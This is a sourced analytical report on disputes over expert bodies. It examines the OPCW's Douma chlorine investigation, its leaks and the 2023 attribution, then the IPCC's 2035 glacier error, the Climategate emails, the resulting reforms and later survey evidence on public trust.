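In April 2019 Russia sent the OPCW detailed comments on the report, and the OPCW (2019) published them with its replies. Russia argued that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, but it did not dispute that chlorine gas might have been present on them.

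### How the cylinders reached their positions

The most important disagreement was over whether the cylinders fell from the air or someone carried them upstairs. If they fell, government forces or their allies must have dropped them, because the rebels had no aircraft. If someone carried them, the rebels had probably staged the scene.

The Fact-Finding Mission asked experts from three countries for separate studies. The experts used computer models of a steel cylinder striking reinforced concrete to work out which speeds and angles could have caused the damage. They concluded that the first cylinder had hit the roof and walls above the terrace, which slowed it down, and had then broken the terrace floor without falling through. They also concluded that the second cylinder had gone through the roof, hit the bedroom floor at a lower speed and carried on to the bed.

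Ian Henderson, a South African engineer and one of the OPCW's first inspection team leaders, argued instead that someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand, in a 15-page assessment that leaked in May 2019. The most detailed reply is *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* by Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources and is strongly critical of the dissenters.

Henderson assumed that the cylinders would have fallen from at least 500 metres, because Syrian helicopters usually flew high to avoid gunfire. His model reproduced the damage on the terrace only at speeds well below those of such a fall. Russia made a similar argument. It inferred from the Mission's graphs that the experts had assumed impacts at 30 to 60 metres per second, which correspond to falls of about 45 to 180 metres, but it said that helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns.

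The arithmetic is sound. Without air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* reaches a speed equal to the square root of 2 × *g* × *h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives about 60 metres per second for a fall of 180 metres and about 100 for a fall of 500 metres. Impact energy is proportional to height, so it would be nearly three times as great for the 500-metre fall.

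However, this shows only that the cylinder hit the terrace fairly slowly. As Bellingcat points out, a helicopter could have flown lower than usual, particularly after dark, and Henderson had no evidence that this one did not. Hitting the wall first would also have slowed the cylinder. Henderson rejected that possibility because he saw too little damage to the rest of the cylinder. But the Mission's experts simulated such a collision and found that the damage was consistent with it.

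The Mission also left a gap in its case, because it showed that a falling cylinder could have caused the damage but not that a helicopter had dropped one. It refused to discuss aircraft or altitude, saying that its mandate did not cover them.

Henderson also thought the hole in the terrace looked more like damage from a mortar or rocket. He pointed to the bent steel bars, the blackened concrete and a similar hole in a nearby roof. The Mission had considered an explosion but thought it unlikely, because it did not find the fragment pattern an explosion leaves. A witness said someone had lit a fire in the room below to get rid of the chemical, and inspectors saw what looked like ashes from the fire. Russia added that the laboratories had found the explosive TNT in samples from the bedroom. But they found it in 20 of the 33 environmental samples, as one would expect in a town under bombardment.

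The OPCW added in its later report that a grid of dents on the side of the roof cylinder matched a metal mesh on the terrace. This suggests that the cylinder had struck the mesh at speed, which is difficult to reconcile with an explosion and someone then carefully placing the cylinder.

The bedroom cylinder is harder to explain. Its valve was still in place, and Henderson argued that the cylinder could not have passed through the roof with the valve intact and its metal fins bent as they were. Russia said the hole was more than twice as wide as the cylinder. The OPCW replied that the cylinder had landed flat, so its length mattered as well as its width. The hole measured about 166 by 105 centimetres and the cylinder 140 by 35, without its frame. Bellingcat found that Henderson's illustration showed the cylinder about 8 centimetres too long and in its deformed state, which made the hole look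 too small. These replies make a fall plausible, but a reader who has seen only the photographs could reasonably doubt it.

That is why critics wanted the engineering studies. The OPCW released their conclusions, some diagrams and graphs, and a general description of the methods. It did not name the experts, and Russia complained that the OPCW had given no specific calculations. When Russia read one graph as showing a fall from 150 metres, the OPCW answered that it had not assumed any particular height, but it did not explain the graph. This was too little information for independent engineers to check the models. They could not check Henderson's model either, because the leaked document was a summary without the simulation or most of its data.

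### What the chlorine compounds could prove

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the inspectors looked for compounds it leaves behind. One was bornyl chloride, which forms in conifer wood. Its presence alone proves little, because hydrochloric acid can also produce it. Another was trichlorophenol, which forms when chlorine reacts with phenols. Hydrochloric acid does not produce it, but household bleach can.

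The Mission therefore could not use these compounds alone to rule out bleach. It favored chlorine gas as the explanation because it saw no bleach stains at either site and because metal objects throughout the bedroom apartment, including lamps and drawer handles, had corroded. This evidence is enough to call chlorine gas "likely" but not to support a stronger conclusion.

The second dissenter, whom the OPCW calls Inspector B, helped write an interim report in mid-2018. He apparently wrote an internal email objecting to a revised draft, which described the levels of chlorine compounds as "high". In most samples the levels were a few parts per billion. A dissenter known as "Alex", probably the same person, later said through supporters that the buildings contained no more of these compounds than ordinary streets. He gave no figures, according to *Leaked OPCW documents*, an analysis on al-bab,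 a website about the Middle East. Low levels do not rule out chlorine, because the inspectors took their samples two weeks after the attack.

Russia also made a reasonable point about the two laboratories that had analysed the same 33 environmental samples, saying that their results for chlorine compounds matched in only one case. The OPCW replied only that each laboratory's findings were "considered factual", which did not explain the difference.

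The Investigation and Identification Team later focused on tetrachlorophenol, which has one more chlorine atom than trichlorophenol. Each chlorine atom added to the molecule makes it harder to add another. Bleach can produce trichlorophenol, but the team's expert found no record of it producing tetrachlorophenol, which requires a more reactive substance such as chlorine gas. Laboratories detected tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint from the bedroom.

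The team considered whether the tetrachlorophenol could have come from a pesticide. It is a minor ingredient of an old wood preservative, but the laboratories did not find the preservative's main ingredient in the samples. A control sample of concrete from 20 metres away contained no reportable chlorinated phenols, which contradicts the claim that these compounds were everywhere.

The levels were also highest under the cylinder and lower in the street, as they would be if gas had come from the roof. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine to see how much more trichlorophenol would form. It increased a hundredfold in some pieces but only fivefold in others, which meant that the latter had already reacted heavily. These pieces had been near the floor, where chlorine, which is heavier than air, collects. To fake this pattern, someone would have had to apply different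 strengths of bleach in different places and guess which objects the inspectors would sample.

The chemical evidence still has two weaknesses. A third party collected the concrete from under the roof cylinder on 8 April 2018, and it did not reach an OPCW laboratory until July, although the team could reconstruct who had held it. Tetrachlorophenol is also a less certain sign of a chlorine attack than the 2023 report suggests, because the OPCW's 2019 report listed it, along with farm and household pesticides, in dust from the tunnel to the hospital. Chlorine may have reached the tunnel, since its entrance is about 50 metres from the building where people died and witnesses saw a greenish cloud nearby.

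### Whether the symptoms fitted chlorine

The Mission heard two incompatible accounts from the hospital. Some medical staff said patients were suffering from dust and smoke, and that panic began when a stranger came in shouting "Chemical!" Others described patients who foamed at the mouth, struggled to breathe and smelled of chlorine. Videos showed the dead with heavy foam on their faces and no visible wounds. Many of them seemed to have collapsed before they could try to escape.

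This puzzled the inspectors because chlorine usually gives people time to flee. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists at a June 2018 meeting saw no correlation between the symptoms and chlorine exposure. The first draft of the interim report said that some of the symptoms were inconsistent with chlorine. It listed two possibilities, another chemical or a non-chemical incident, and said that there was not enough evidence to decide between them. Alex's supporters wrongly described this draft as saying that there had been no chemical attack.

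The Mission's final report said that the symptoms indicated an irritant or toxic substance, but that the Mission could not identify which one without autopsies. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) suggested that an unusually heavy dose of chlorine might explain the unusually severe effects.

The Investigation and Identification Team tested that idea by giving anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had not worked on the case, and by obtaining two separate computer models of how gas would have spread through the building. The team estimated that the chlorine concentration had reached at least 1,000 parts per million. Chlorine kills within minutes at concentrations above 400. In the models, people on the third floor had about 20 seconds to get out and those on the second floor had about a minute.

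The models may also explain why so many people died on the stairs and upper floors. People in opposition areas had learned to go upstairs in a chemical attack, because chlorine sinks. In this building the gas was coming from the roof, so people who went upstairs moved closer to it.

In 2019, Russia asked how 60 to 70 kilograms of chlorine, escaping through a three-centimetre opening into a well-ventilated room, could have killed people two floors below. The OPCW replied that it had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the amount of gas. A rough calculation shows there was enough. Sixty kilograms of chlorine make about 20 cubic metres of gas, which could bring 20,000 cubic metres of air to 1,000 parts per million, and a small apartment block holds much less air than that. However, the OPCW acknowledged in 2023 that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine, and that they might not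 be enough for a diagnosis on their own.

### The leaks and the confidentiality inquiry

Henderson handed in his assessment on 28 February 2019, the day before the Mission published its final report. He said he had been trying to submit it since 15 February. On 14 March he wrote to the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, that about 20 inspectors were concerned. He said the final report did not reflect the views of everyone who had gone to Douma, and that only one of its authors had worked there. A group of British academics published his assessment on its website in May. WikiLeaks began publishing emails and drafts in November.

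Russia may have had the assessment before it became public. Bellingcat noticed that parts of Russia's April 2019 comments closely resembled it, and Arias said it might have leaked as early as March. The resemblance is suggestive, but two engineers looking at the same photographs could have raised similar points.

The leaked drafts of the interim report showed that OPCW managers had cut it from 116 pages to 34 and then to 26. According to al-bab, most of the cuts were to annexes, and much of the material returned in the final report. Managers also accepted all three wording changes requested in the dissenting email. For example, the revised draft had called the cylinders a "likely" source of the chemical, and the final report called them a "possible" one.

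Other emails showed a dispute over whether to mention that the inspectors had found only traces of chlorine compounds. Four inspectors had persuaded the team leader, Sami Barrek, to include this, but he removed it a day before publication. One inspector warned that without it, some readers would treat the compounds as proof of an attack. Another feared that the word "trace" would mislead people in the other direction, and proposed a compromise. Barrek said most of the team supported him.

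In February 2020 the OPCW released the results of an inquiry into the leaks. The deputy director-general oversaw it, and outside investigators interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A" and says he was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission. It describes his role as minor. He had helped with samples and measurements while stationed in Damascus, and had later listed the information on the cylinders and worked out what further studies would require. The team leader told him not to contact outsiders, but he approached university professors anyway and gave them a USB drive containing highly confidential material. He then misled a senior official to get written approval.

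According to the OPCW, Inspector B did belong to the Mission but never left its Damascus command post because he had not completed the necessary training. He raised concerns about the interim report and then agreed to it in writing. He left the organisation in August 2018, before the Mission did most of its analysis, but continued to discuss confidential information with former colleagues. Neither man cooperated with the inquiry, which found that both had seriously breached confidentiality but did not find enough evidence that either had given the assessment to the website.

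Parts of this account are disputed. Henderson said that the OPCW had assigned him to analyse the cylinders and that a director had approved his work with the engineers. Al-bab reports that the OPCW paid for the university help. A colleague protested in an email that Henderson had visited Douma three times with the Mission and was its only engineer. The inquiry examined whether the inspectors had broken secrecy rules, not whether Henderson's engineering was correct, so its findings about his conduct are no reason to reject his conclusions.

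### How the OPCW handled the dissent, and whether the dissenters were right

The OPCW dealt reasonably well with the disagreements over wording. Staff argued, managers decided, and the final report adopted several of the dissenters' corrections.

The OPCW dealt badly with Henderson's assessment. The final report did not mention that an inspector had reached a different conclusion about the cylinders. The assessment arrived too late for the Mission to answer it in full, but the Mission could have delayed publication or added a note afterwards. The OPCW's press office made matters worse by first saying that Henderson had never been part of the Mission. It later explained that he had assisted the Mission.

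The OPCW later said it had left the assessment out because manual placement "pointed at possible attribution", which was beyond the Mission's mandate. This is a poor reason, because if someone had placed the cylinders by hand, there might have been no chemical attack, and the Mission had to determine whether there had been one. The OPCW did at least pass the assessment to the Investigation and Identification Team, with Henderson's agreement.

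The OPCW also missed a chance to let member states question the whole team. A proposal for all the inspectors to brief member states on the final report failed in the OPCW's Executive Council on 14 March 2019, according to the *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, which critics of the investigation wrote. A dissenting note in the Douma report, like the Chinese expert's footnotes on North Korea, would have shown readers exactly what was in dispute and made the leaks less damaging.

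Inspector B was right that the symptoms were puzzling and that the evidence in mid-2018 did not justify calling the cylinders the "likely" source. Henderson was right that the engineering needed closer examination, but his main conclusion was probably wrong. It depended on an assumption about altitude that he could not support, and he offered hardly any direct evidence that anyone had carried the cylinders into place. The later findings on the dents and the spread of the gas make it even less likely that anyone did.

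Both inspectors raised points that others could check, which is a mark of fair criticism. Russia's 2019 comments also addressed the evidence, and a few exposed gaps in it. But when the new OPCW team asked Russia in January 2022 for information to support the Russian account, Russia repeated that the team was unlawful and supplied nothing further.

### The 2023 attribution

The Investigation and Identification Team worked on Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. It reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples. Ten outside experts took part, including several who had not worked on the case before. They simulated almost 80,000 paths that the cylinders could have taken, and two institutions ran drop tests with real cylinders.

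Syria did not let the team visit the sites. It had promised in 2018 to keep the two cylinders safe for its own investigation, but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that they no longer existed, reportedly because of an airstrike a month earlier. The team had to rely on photographs, measurements and fragments that the first inspectors had collected.

The OPCW team tested four scenarios: an aircraft dropped the chemical weapons; someone brought them to the buildings and used them there; they were launched from the ground or delivered in some other way; or there was no chemical attack, and someone added chemicals afterwards to blame the government. The team also considered whether a rogue unit could have acted alone.

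The team examined specific claims by Syria and Russia about the alleged staging, such as actors in the hospital, bodies brought from elsewhere, bleach on the walls and cylinders pushed off neighbouring buildings. The bodies showed no wounds from bombing, and their stiffness was consistent with deaths on the evening of 7 April. The team found no concrete evidence for any of these claims and said that Syria and Russia had provided none.

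The OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 7:10 and 7:40 that evening. It had taken off from Dumayr airbase and was operating under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite unit leading the offensive. Volunteers who tracked aircraft had reported two helicopters leaving Dumayr, and two of the same type over Douma at about the time of the attack. The chlorine from the roof cylinder killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name.

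The team based its conclusion partly on how closely the metal frames and plates at Douma resembled those found after chlorine attacks in Saraqib and Ltamenah, which it had already blamed on the Syrian air force. The resemblance strengthens the conclusion for readers who accept those earlier findings, but not for those who doubt the team's methods. The published report also leaves out some names and other details, so outsiders cannot check everything.

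Syria rejected the finding, according to Sight Magazine's *Syria denies OPCW's findings on chemical weapon attack in 2018*. In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Piers Robinson, a long-standing critic of the investigation, called the report another attempt "to cover up the truth". Even so, the team had said that an aircraft dropped the cylinders, which the Fact-Finding Mission would not say, and had given much fuller reasons for ruling out a staged attack.

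### Evidence since Assad's fall

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The following month, two doctors and a nurse who had treated casualties in Douma told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had pressured them to give false testimony to international investigators and deny that there had been a chemical attack.

The medics' accounts fit what the OPCW had reported two years earlier, while Assad was still in power. Several sources had told its team of threats against medical staff and rescuers who knew about the attack. These reports weaken the hospital testimony about dust and panic, which was some of the best evidence for the Assad government's version of events. But the OPCW does not reveal whom it interviewed, so outsiders cannot tell which statements in the 2019 report to discount. The medics, who once had reasons to fear the Assad government, also had reasons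 to please the new authorities. Their accounts are still more persuasive because they match the physical evidence.

The new Syrian government has let OPCW inspectors visit sites and handed over documents about the old chemical weapons programme. Flight logs or orders from Dumayr airbase for 7 April 2018 would allow a direct test of the 2023 finding.

In 2026 Syria was also preparing to try people for chemical attacks. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that prosecutors should not charge any detainee unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. For Douma, the OPCW has identified the incident, the airbase and the force in command. But it has no power to decide whether an individual is guilty, and a court would need stronger proof than "reasonable grounds". Defence lawyers could also demand to see the engineering studies that the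 OPCW has not released.

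## How did a false claim and a set of stolen emails damage the IPCC?

In November 2009 a hacker published more than 1,000 emails from a British climate research centre, some of whose scientists had helped to write the IPCC's reports on climate change. Within weeks, the press exposed a false claim in the IPCC's 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty but criticised their secrecy. Neither episode overturned the IPCC's main findings, but both exposed faults, and the IPCC made the damage worse by responding slowly and defensively. It later reformed many of its procedures but kept outsiders off its new executive committee.

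### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, 194 of them in 2010, but volunteer scientists write its reports. They are divided into three working groups, which assess published research on the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors, and the scientists who lead each working group choose among the nominees. Each chapter's lead authors decide its final content. Each chapter also has at least two review editors, who are supposed to make sure the authors take reviewers' comments seriously.

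Any interested expert can ask to review the first draft. Experts and governments then review a second draft and a draft summary for policymakers. According to the IPCC (2024), authors answer every comment on these drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the final report. Its Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, received 206,478 comments.

At the end, governments meet to approve the summary line by line, but they accept the chapters as a whole without debating the wording (IPCC, 2024). The scientists attend and can reject changes that the chapters do not support. These meetings last for days and often end with an all-night session, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. In a survey for the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by a body of national science academies, respondents raised more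 concerns about this stage than about any other. Many suspected that governments reinterpreted findings for political reasons.

### The 1996 accusation against a lead author

An early attack on the IPCC concerned revisions to a chapter of its second assessment on whether people were already changing the climate. Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist, led the chapter. He revised it after governments meeting in Madrid in November 1995 approved a summary stating that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

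In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. He said the authors had changed or deleted more than 15 sections and removed expressions of doubt after the scientists had accepted the text. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions, made similar accusations.

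The chapter had been changed, and one deleted sentence had stated that none of the studies cited showed clear evidence that greenhouse gases had caused the observed warming. But Santer and his colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules required them to respond to the comments they had received, including those made in Madrid, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's leaders backed them. Seitz had not worked on the report and offered no scientific evidence against the chapter's conclusion.

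The accusation was hard to rebut briefly because the rules on late changes were vague. The IPCC introduced review editors for its next assessment. Under its current rules, authors can change an accepted chapter only to correct minor errors or to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must provide a written list of any changes made for consistency.

### How the 2035 claim got into print

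The glacier claim appeared in the Asia chapter of the nearly thousand-page 2007 report on the effects of climate change. The chapter said there was a very high likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by predicting that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The Himalayan glaciers covered only about 33,000 square kilometres at the time.

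Yale Climate Connections traced most of the passage to an April 1999 article in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. The magazine attributed the 2035 date to a study by Syed Iqbal Hasnain, an Indian glaciologist, but the study was never published and contained nothing like the quotation. The area figures came from a paper by the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350, not 2035.

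A table in the IPCC chapter repeated one of the magazine's arithmetical errors. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but the magazine had divided by 21 instead of 121, which gave 135 metres a year.

However, the chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF as its source. That report contained the 2035 claim, taken from a *New Scientist* article, but not the area figures or the faulty calculation. Yale Climate Connections suggests that one author copied the magazine's text into the draft and that another, looking for a source later, attached the WWF report. This is speculation, but it fits the review record.

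No reviewer of the first draft criticised the claim. On the second draft, David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, pointed out a contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one", and left the text as it was. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University wrote that some glaciers in the western Himalayas seemed to be growing, and recommended papers on the subject. The authors replied that they had been unable to get hold of the papers. When another reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, the authors added two more, including the WWF report.

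Governments noticed the problem too. Japan questioned how certain the claim was, and India called the version in the draft summary "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to support it or delete it. The 2035 date was not in the summary that governments approved, but it stayed in the chapter.

Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist and a lead author in the IPCC's working group on the physical climate, says he alerted the IPCC to the mistake in 2006. His group's report covered the world's glaciers in detail and did not make the claim. After the mistake came to light, Kaser and three other glaciologists calculated in a letter to *Science* that the Himalayan glaciers would have had to melt 25 times faster than they had in the late twentieth century to vanish by 2035.

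The IPCC allowed authors to use "grey literature", meaning sources that a journal has not peer-reviewed, but required them to check the quality of these sources and label them. The InterAcademy Council found the rules adequate and blamed the people who had not followed them. The authors had not properly considered good comments or checked the WWF report, and the review editors had not made them do so.

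### The chair's response and the retraction

The mistake attracted little public attention for almost three years. In November 2009 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, released a paper by a retired government glaciologist, V. K. Raina, who doubted that global warming was making Himalayan glaciers retreat abnormally fast. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The paper had weaknesses, and many Himalayan glaciers were shrinking. But Raina was right to doubt that they were about to vanish, and Pachauri's insult made the later retraction more embarrassing.

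In December 2009 journalists and glaciologists publicised the 2035 mistake. In a statement on 20 January 2010, the IPCC called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretted that the authors had not applied its standards properly. The InterAcademy Council noted that this came more than a month after the error became widely known, and that the IPCC still did not say plainly that it had made an error or would publish a correction. IPCC leaders blamed a vacant communications post and poor contact with the working groups, which had disbanded after finishing their reports.

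In August, Pachauri told reporters that he regretted "the one error found", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures* (2010). But in February the IPCC had admitted another error, overstating how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, using a figure from a Dutch government agency. The agency then reviewed the 2007 report on the effects of climate change and found that the errors did not undermine the IPCC's main conclusions. It also found that the summary emphasised harmful effects more than the chapters did, a choice that governments had approved.

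### The stolen emails

The emails came from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which helped compile one of the main records of global temperature. They appeared online a few weeks before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. British police later concluded that the hacker had broken in from outside the university, but they never identified the person, so it is unknown whether any government was involved.

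At least one government used the emails. Before the conference, Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator, Mohammad Al-Sabban, told the BBC that they seemed to show that human activity had no relationship whatsoever to climate change.

The best-known email dated from 1999. In it, Phil Jones, who later became the unit's director, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" in a graph to "hide the decline". Critics took this as a confession that he had concealed a fall in global temperature, but there had been no such fall, because 1998 had been the hottest year on record.

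The decline was in temperatures inferred from tree rings, which scientists use to estimate the climate before thermometers existed. One set of tree-ring data matched thermometer readings until about 1960, then showed cooling while thermometers showed warming. Jones left out the post-1960 tree-ring data and continued the curve with thermometer readings. By "trick" he meant a clever method. Michael Mann, an American climate scientist, had shown the two kinds of data together in a 1998 article in *Nature*.

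Jones still deserved criticism for the graph, which appeared on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report without an explanation of what he had done. Readers needed to know about the mismatch because if these tree rings did not reflect recent warming, they might not reflect warm periods centuries ago either. Scientists had discussed the problem openly in journals, and the IPCC discussed it in its 2007 report, but people who saw only the graph could not have known about it.

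The other famous phrase came from Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist based in the United States. In October 2009 he wrote that scientists could not account for "the lack of warming at the moment" and called this "a travesty". He was complaining about poor measurements. In a paper published that year, he had argued that satellites and ocean instruments were not good enough to show where the extra heat went in a relatively cool year such as 2008. Critics alleged that he was privately admitting that global warming had stopped, but he did not doubt that the planet was warming over the long term.

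A less famous email directly concerned the IPCC and is harder to excuse. In 2004 Jones told Mann that he and Trenberth would keep two papers out of the next report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!" Jones and Trenberth jointly led the relevant chapter. The final version discussed both papers, though one was missing from the drafts and was added only after a reviewer complained. Jones had at least expressed a wish to exclude research for bad reasons, but the review process prevented it.

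### What the inquiries found

In 2010, a House of Commons committee, a scientific panel under Lord Oxburgh, and a team under Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, held Britain's three main inquiries. Russell's inquiry, the most thorough, found no evidence of dishonesty or corruption in the emails, according to Satter's *'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists* (2010). It also found no evidence of behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions, according to The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest'*.

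Russell's team tested one of the critics' main accusations, that the unit had withheld or manipulated temperature data. The team downloaded weather-station records from public sources, wrote its own program in less than two days and found a warming trend similar to the unit's. This is stronger evidence than the team's opinion of the scientists' character, because anyone can repeat the test.

The team was much less satisfied with how the unit had treated its critics. The Associated Press (2010) quoted Russell as finding "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". The team called the 1999 graph misleading because Jones had not explained how he had made it. It also criticised the university for responding unhelpfully to requests under Britain's freedom of information law.

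The worst example also concerned the IPCC's 2007 report. In May 2008, after someone had requested correspondence about the report, Jones asked Mann to delete emails on the subject and to have a colleague do the same. Russell's team found evidence that people might have deleted emails to make them unavailable if someone later requested them. The official who enforces the law said the university had not handled requests properly, but the time limit for a prosecution had passed.

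George Monbiot, a British journalist who accepts climate science, called for Jones to resign when the emails appeared. After Russell's team reported, Monbiot (2010) withdrew the demand in *Filth and Fury*, writing that Jones should stay, "but only just". He thought that critics had provoked Jones beyond endurance, but that Jones had at times violated the scientific principle of openness and might have broken the law.

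Climate sceptics did not consider the matter closed. Andrew Montford, a sceptical British writer, argued that all three inquiries were hurried, vague about their task and too close to the people under investigation. In *Climategate Inquiries*, he pointed out that the university had set up two of them and that the Royal Society had let the unit suggest which of its papers to examine. The unit's say in the selection was a serious weakness in Oxburgh's inquiry, which examined only eleven papers and produced a report of a few pages. This weakness does not affect the test of the temperature data.

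### The InterAcademy Council review

None of the British inquiries examined how the IPCC worked. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council to do so. The council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They had about four months for the review and gathered the views of more than 400 people, including John Christy, an American climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC.

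The UN Environment Programme, which had co-founded the IPCC, paid for much of the review, with help from seven governments and the World Meteorological Organization. A sceptic could fairly question the review's independence, but Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel* called the result "unexpectedly scathing".

The committee examined the IPCC's procedures, management and communications. It did not examine climate science or whether the IPCC had represented it correctly. It also declined to investigate claims that Pachauri's work for energy companies gave him a conflict of interest. Pachauri said he had disclosed his role on the board of one company and that he passed his fees on to non-profit organisations.

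The committee judged the IPCC's process a success overall but found that the panel's management had hardly changed since 1988. The 2007 assessment had drawn 90,000 comments, too many for authors to consider carefully, and review editors did not always make authors explain why they had rejected a comment. The working group on the effects of climate change had also misused the IPCC's scale of certainty by giving "high confidence", meaning about an eight in ten chance of being right, to statements that rested on little evidence or were too vague to disprove.

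The committee did not recommend a ban on grey literature, because in some fields the IPCC could hardly write a report without it. In the 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references on the physical climate but only 36% of those on limiting emissions, where much of the useful information comes from companies, governments and international agencies.

### Which reforms the IPCC adopted

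Governments considered the recommendations at four meetings between October 2010 and June 2012, according to the IPCC. The decisions on management came in May 2011 (IPCC, 2011).

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Create an executive committee with three independent members | Created the committee without independent members |
| Limit the chair and the working group leaders to one term | Adopted the limit for future elections, but allowed exceptions |
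| Elect an executive director to run the secretariat | Kept an appointed head of the secretariat |
| Adopt a strict policy on conflicts of interest | Adopted a policy in 2011 |
| Label grey literature in reports | Dropped the labels and tightened the rules on quality |
| Require detailed replies only to the most important comments | Kept written replies to every comment |
| Adopt a communications strategy | Adopted one in 2012 |

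The IPCC also adopted a procedure for investigating and correcting mistakes in published reports, which it had lacked when the glacier claim came to light. The committee had discussed such a procedure but not formally recommended it. The IPCC then issued new guidance on how authors should describe uncertainty.

### Whether the reforms answered the critics

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) explains that delegates refused to label grey literature because they found it hard to draw a clear line between peer-reviewed and other work, for example with World Bank reports. Instead, they made authors and review editors more responsible for the quality of every source.

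A label would probably not have stopped the glacier mistake, because the chapter openly cited WWF and the problem was that nobody had checked the claim. The new rules might have helped more. Diab (2011), vice-chair of the review committee, reports in *Climate Change Research* that the IPCC stopped accepting newspapers, magazines, broadcasts and blogs as sources, which would have excluded the *Down to Earth* article. Authors could still have used the WWF report, but only if they showed it was scientifically sound.

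The IPCC has a weaker defence for its executive committee. The InterAcademy Council wanted the committee to include members from outside the IPCC, and preferably some from outside climate science, to make it more credible. In Climate Audit's *IPCC Sabotages an Interacademy Recommendation* (2011), Steve McIntyre, a Canadian blogger and persistent critic of climate research, compared the recommendation with the decision and accused the IPCC of sabotage. His language was hostile, but the documents show he had the facts right. The committee's tasks include overseeing the response to possible errors, and its members include the leaders of the working groups that produce the reports.

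Review editors are not fully independent either, because the working group leaders responsible for a report also choose them. The InterAcademy Council acknowledged that its proposals would not change this. It suggested that a separate group could oversee the review, but was not sure that any scientific body had the standing and capacity for such a large job.

Some scientists who accepted that people were warming the planet wanted to go further. In *Nature* in February 2010, Mike Hulme, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, proposed replacing the IPCC with several smaller bodies after its next assessment. Eduardo Zorita, a climate scientist in Germany, proposed an independent agency with full-time staff, which would reduce the influence of governments and the dependence on volunteers. Governments kept the existing structure. They find it harder to disown a summary they have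 approved themselves, an advantage that a fully independent agency would lack.

The reforms addressed the concerns of critics who wanted the IPCC to make fewer mistakes better than those of critics who distrusted its leaders. Pachauri, whose second term had begun in 2008, was exempt from the new term limit and stayed until 2015. The IPCC could also do little about the secrecy the emails revealed, because universities and national laws determine how scientists share their data and correspondence.

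Under its own principles, the IPCC must review those principles at least every five years. At a meeting in March 2026, governments broadly agreed that the procedures were working well. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some suggested small improvements, others wanted a comprehensive review with no deadline, and the governments left the matter to future meetings.

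## Do attacks change what governments and the public believe?

Attacks on expert panels can reduce public trust. In the best-measured case, the stolen climate emails of 2009, the loss was modest and occurred mainly among people already inclined to doubt the science. Researchers have counted the social media posts that attacked the OPCW's findings on Syria but have not measured whether readers believed the posts. Governments kept voting to support the OPCW's investigations after the Douma leaks, although their votes reflected alliances as well as evidence. A US regulator and a US court continued to rely on the IPCC after the email scandal.

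### Trust in climate scientists after the stolen emails

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and The Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared two surveys of American adults, one of 2,164 people in October and November 2008 and one of 1,001 people that began on 24 December 2009, about a month after the Climategate emails reached the mainstream press. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by nine percentage points, to 74%. The share who thought that global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

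The emails cannot explain all of this. American unemployment rose from 6.6% to 10% over roughly the same period, and people worried about their jobs tend to worry less about other problems. News coverage of climate change had also shrunk since 2007. The polling company Gallup found a decline in concern in spring 2009, months before the hack.

Leiserowitz and colleagues therefore also asked people directly about the emails. Only 29% had heard of them, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the story at least a little. Among those who had followed it, 53% (about 13% of all American adults) said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference and 5% said it had raised their trust. Of the conservatives who had followed the story, 80% reported a loss of trust, compared with 9% of the liberals.

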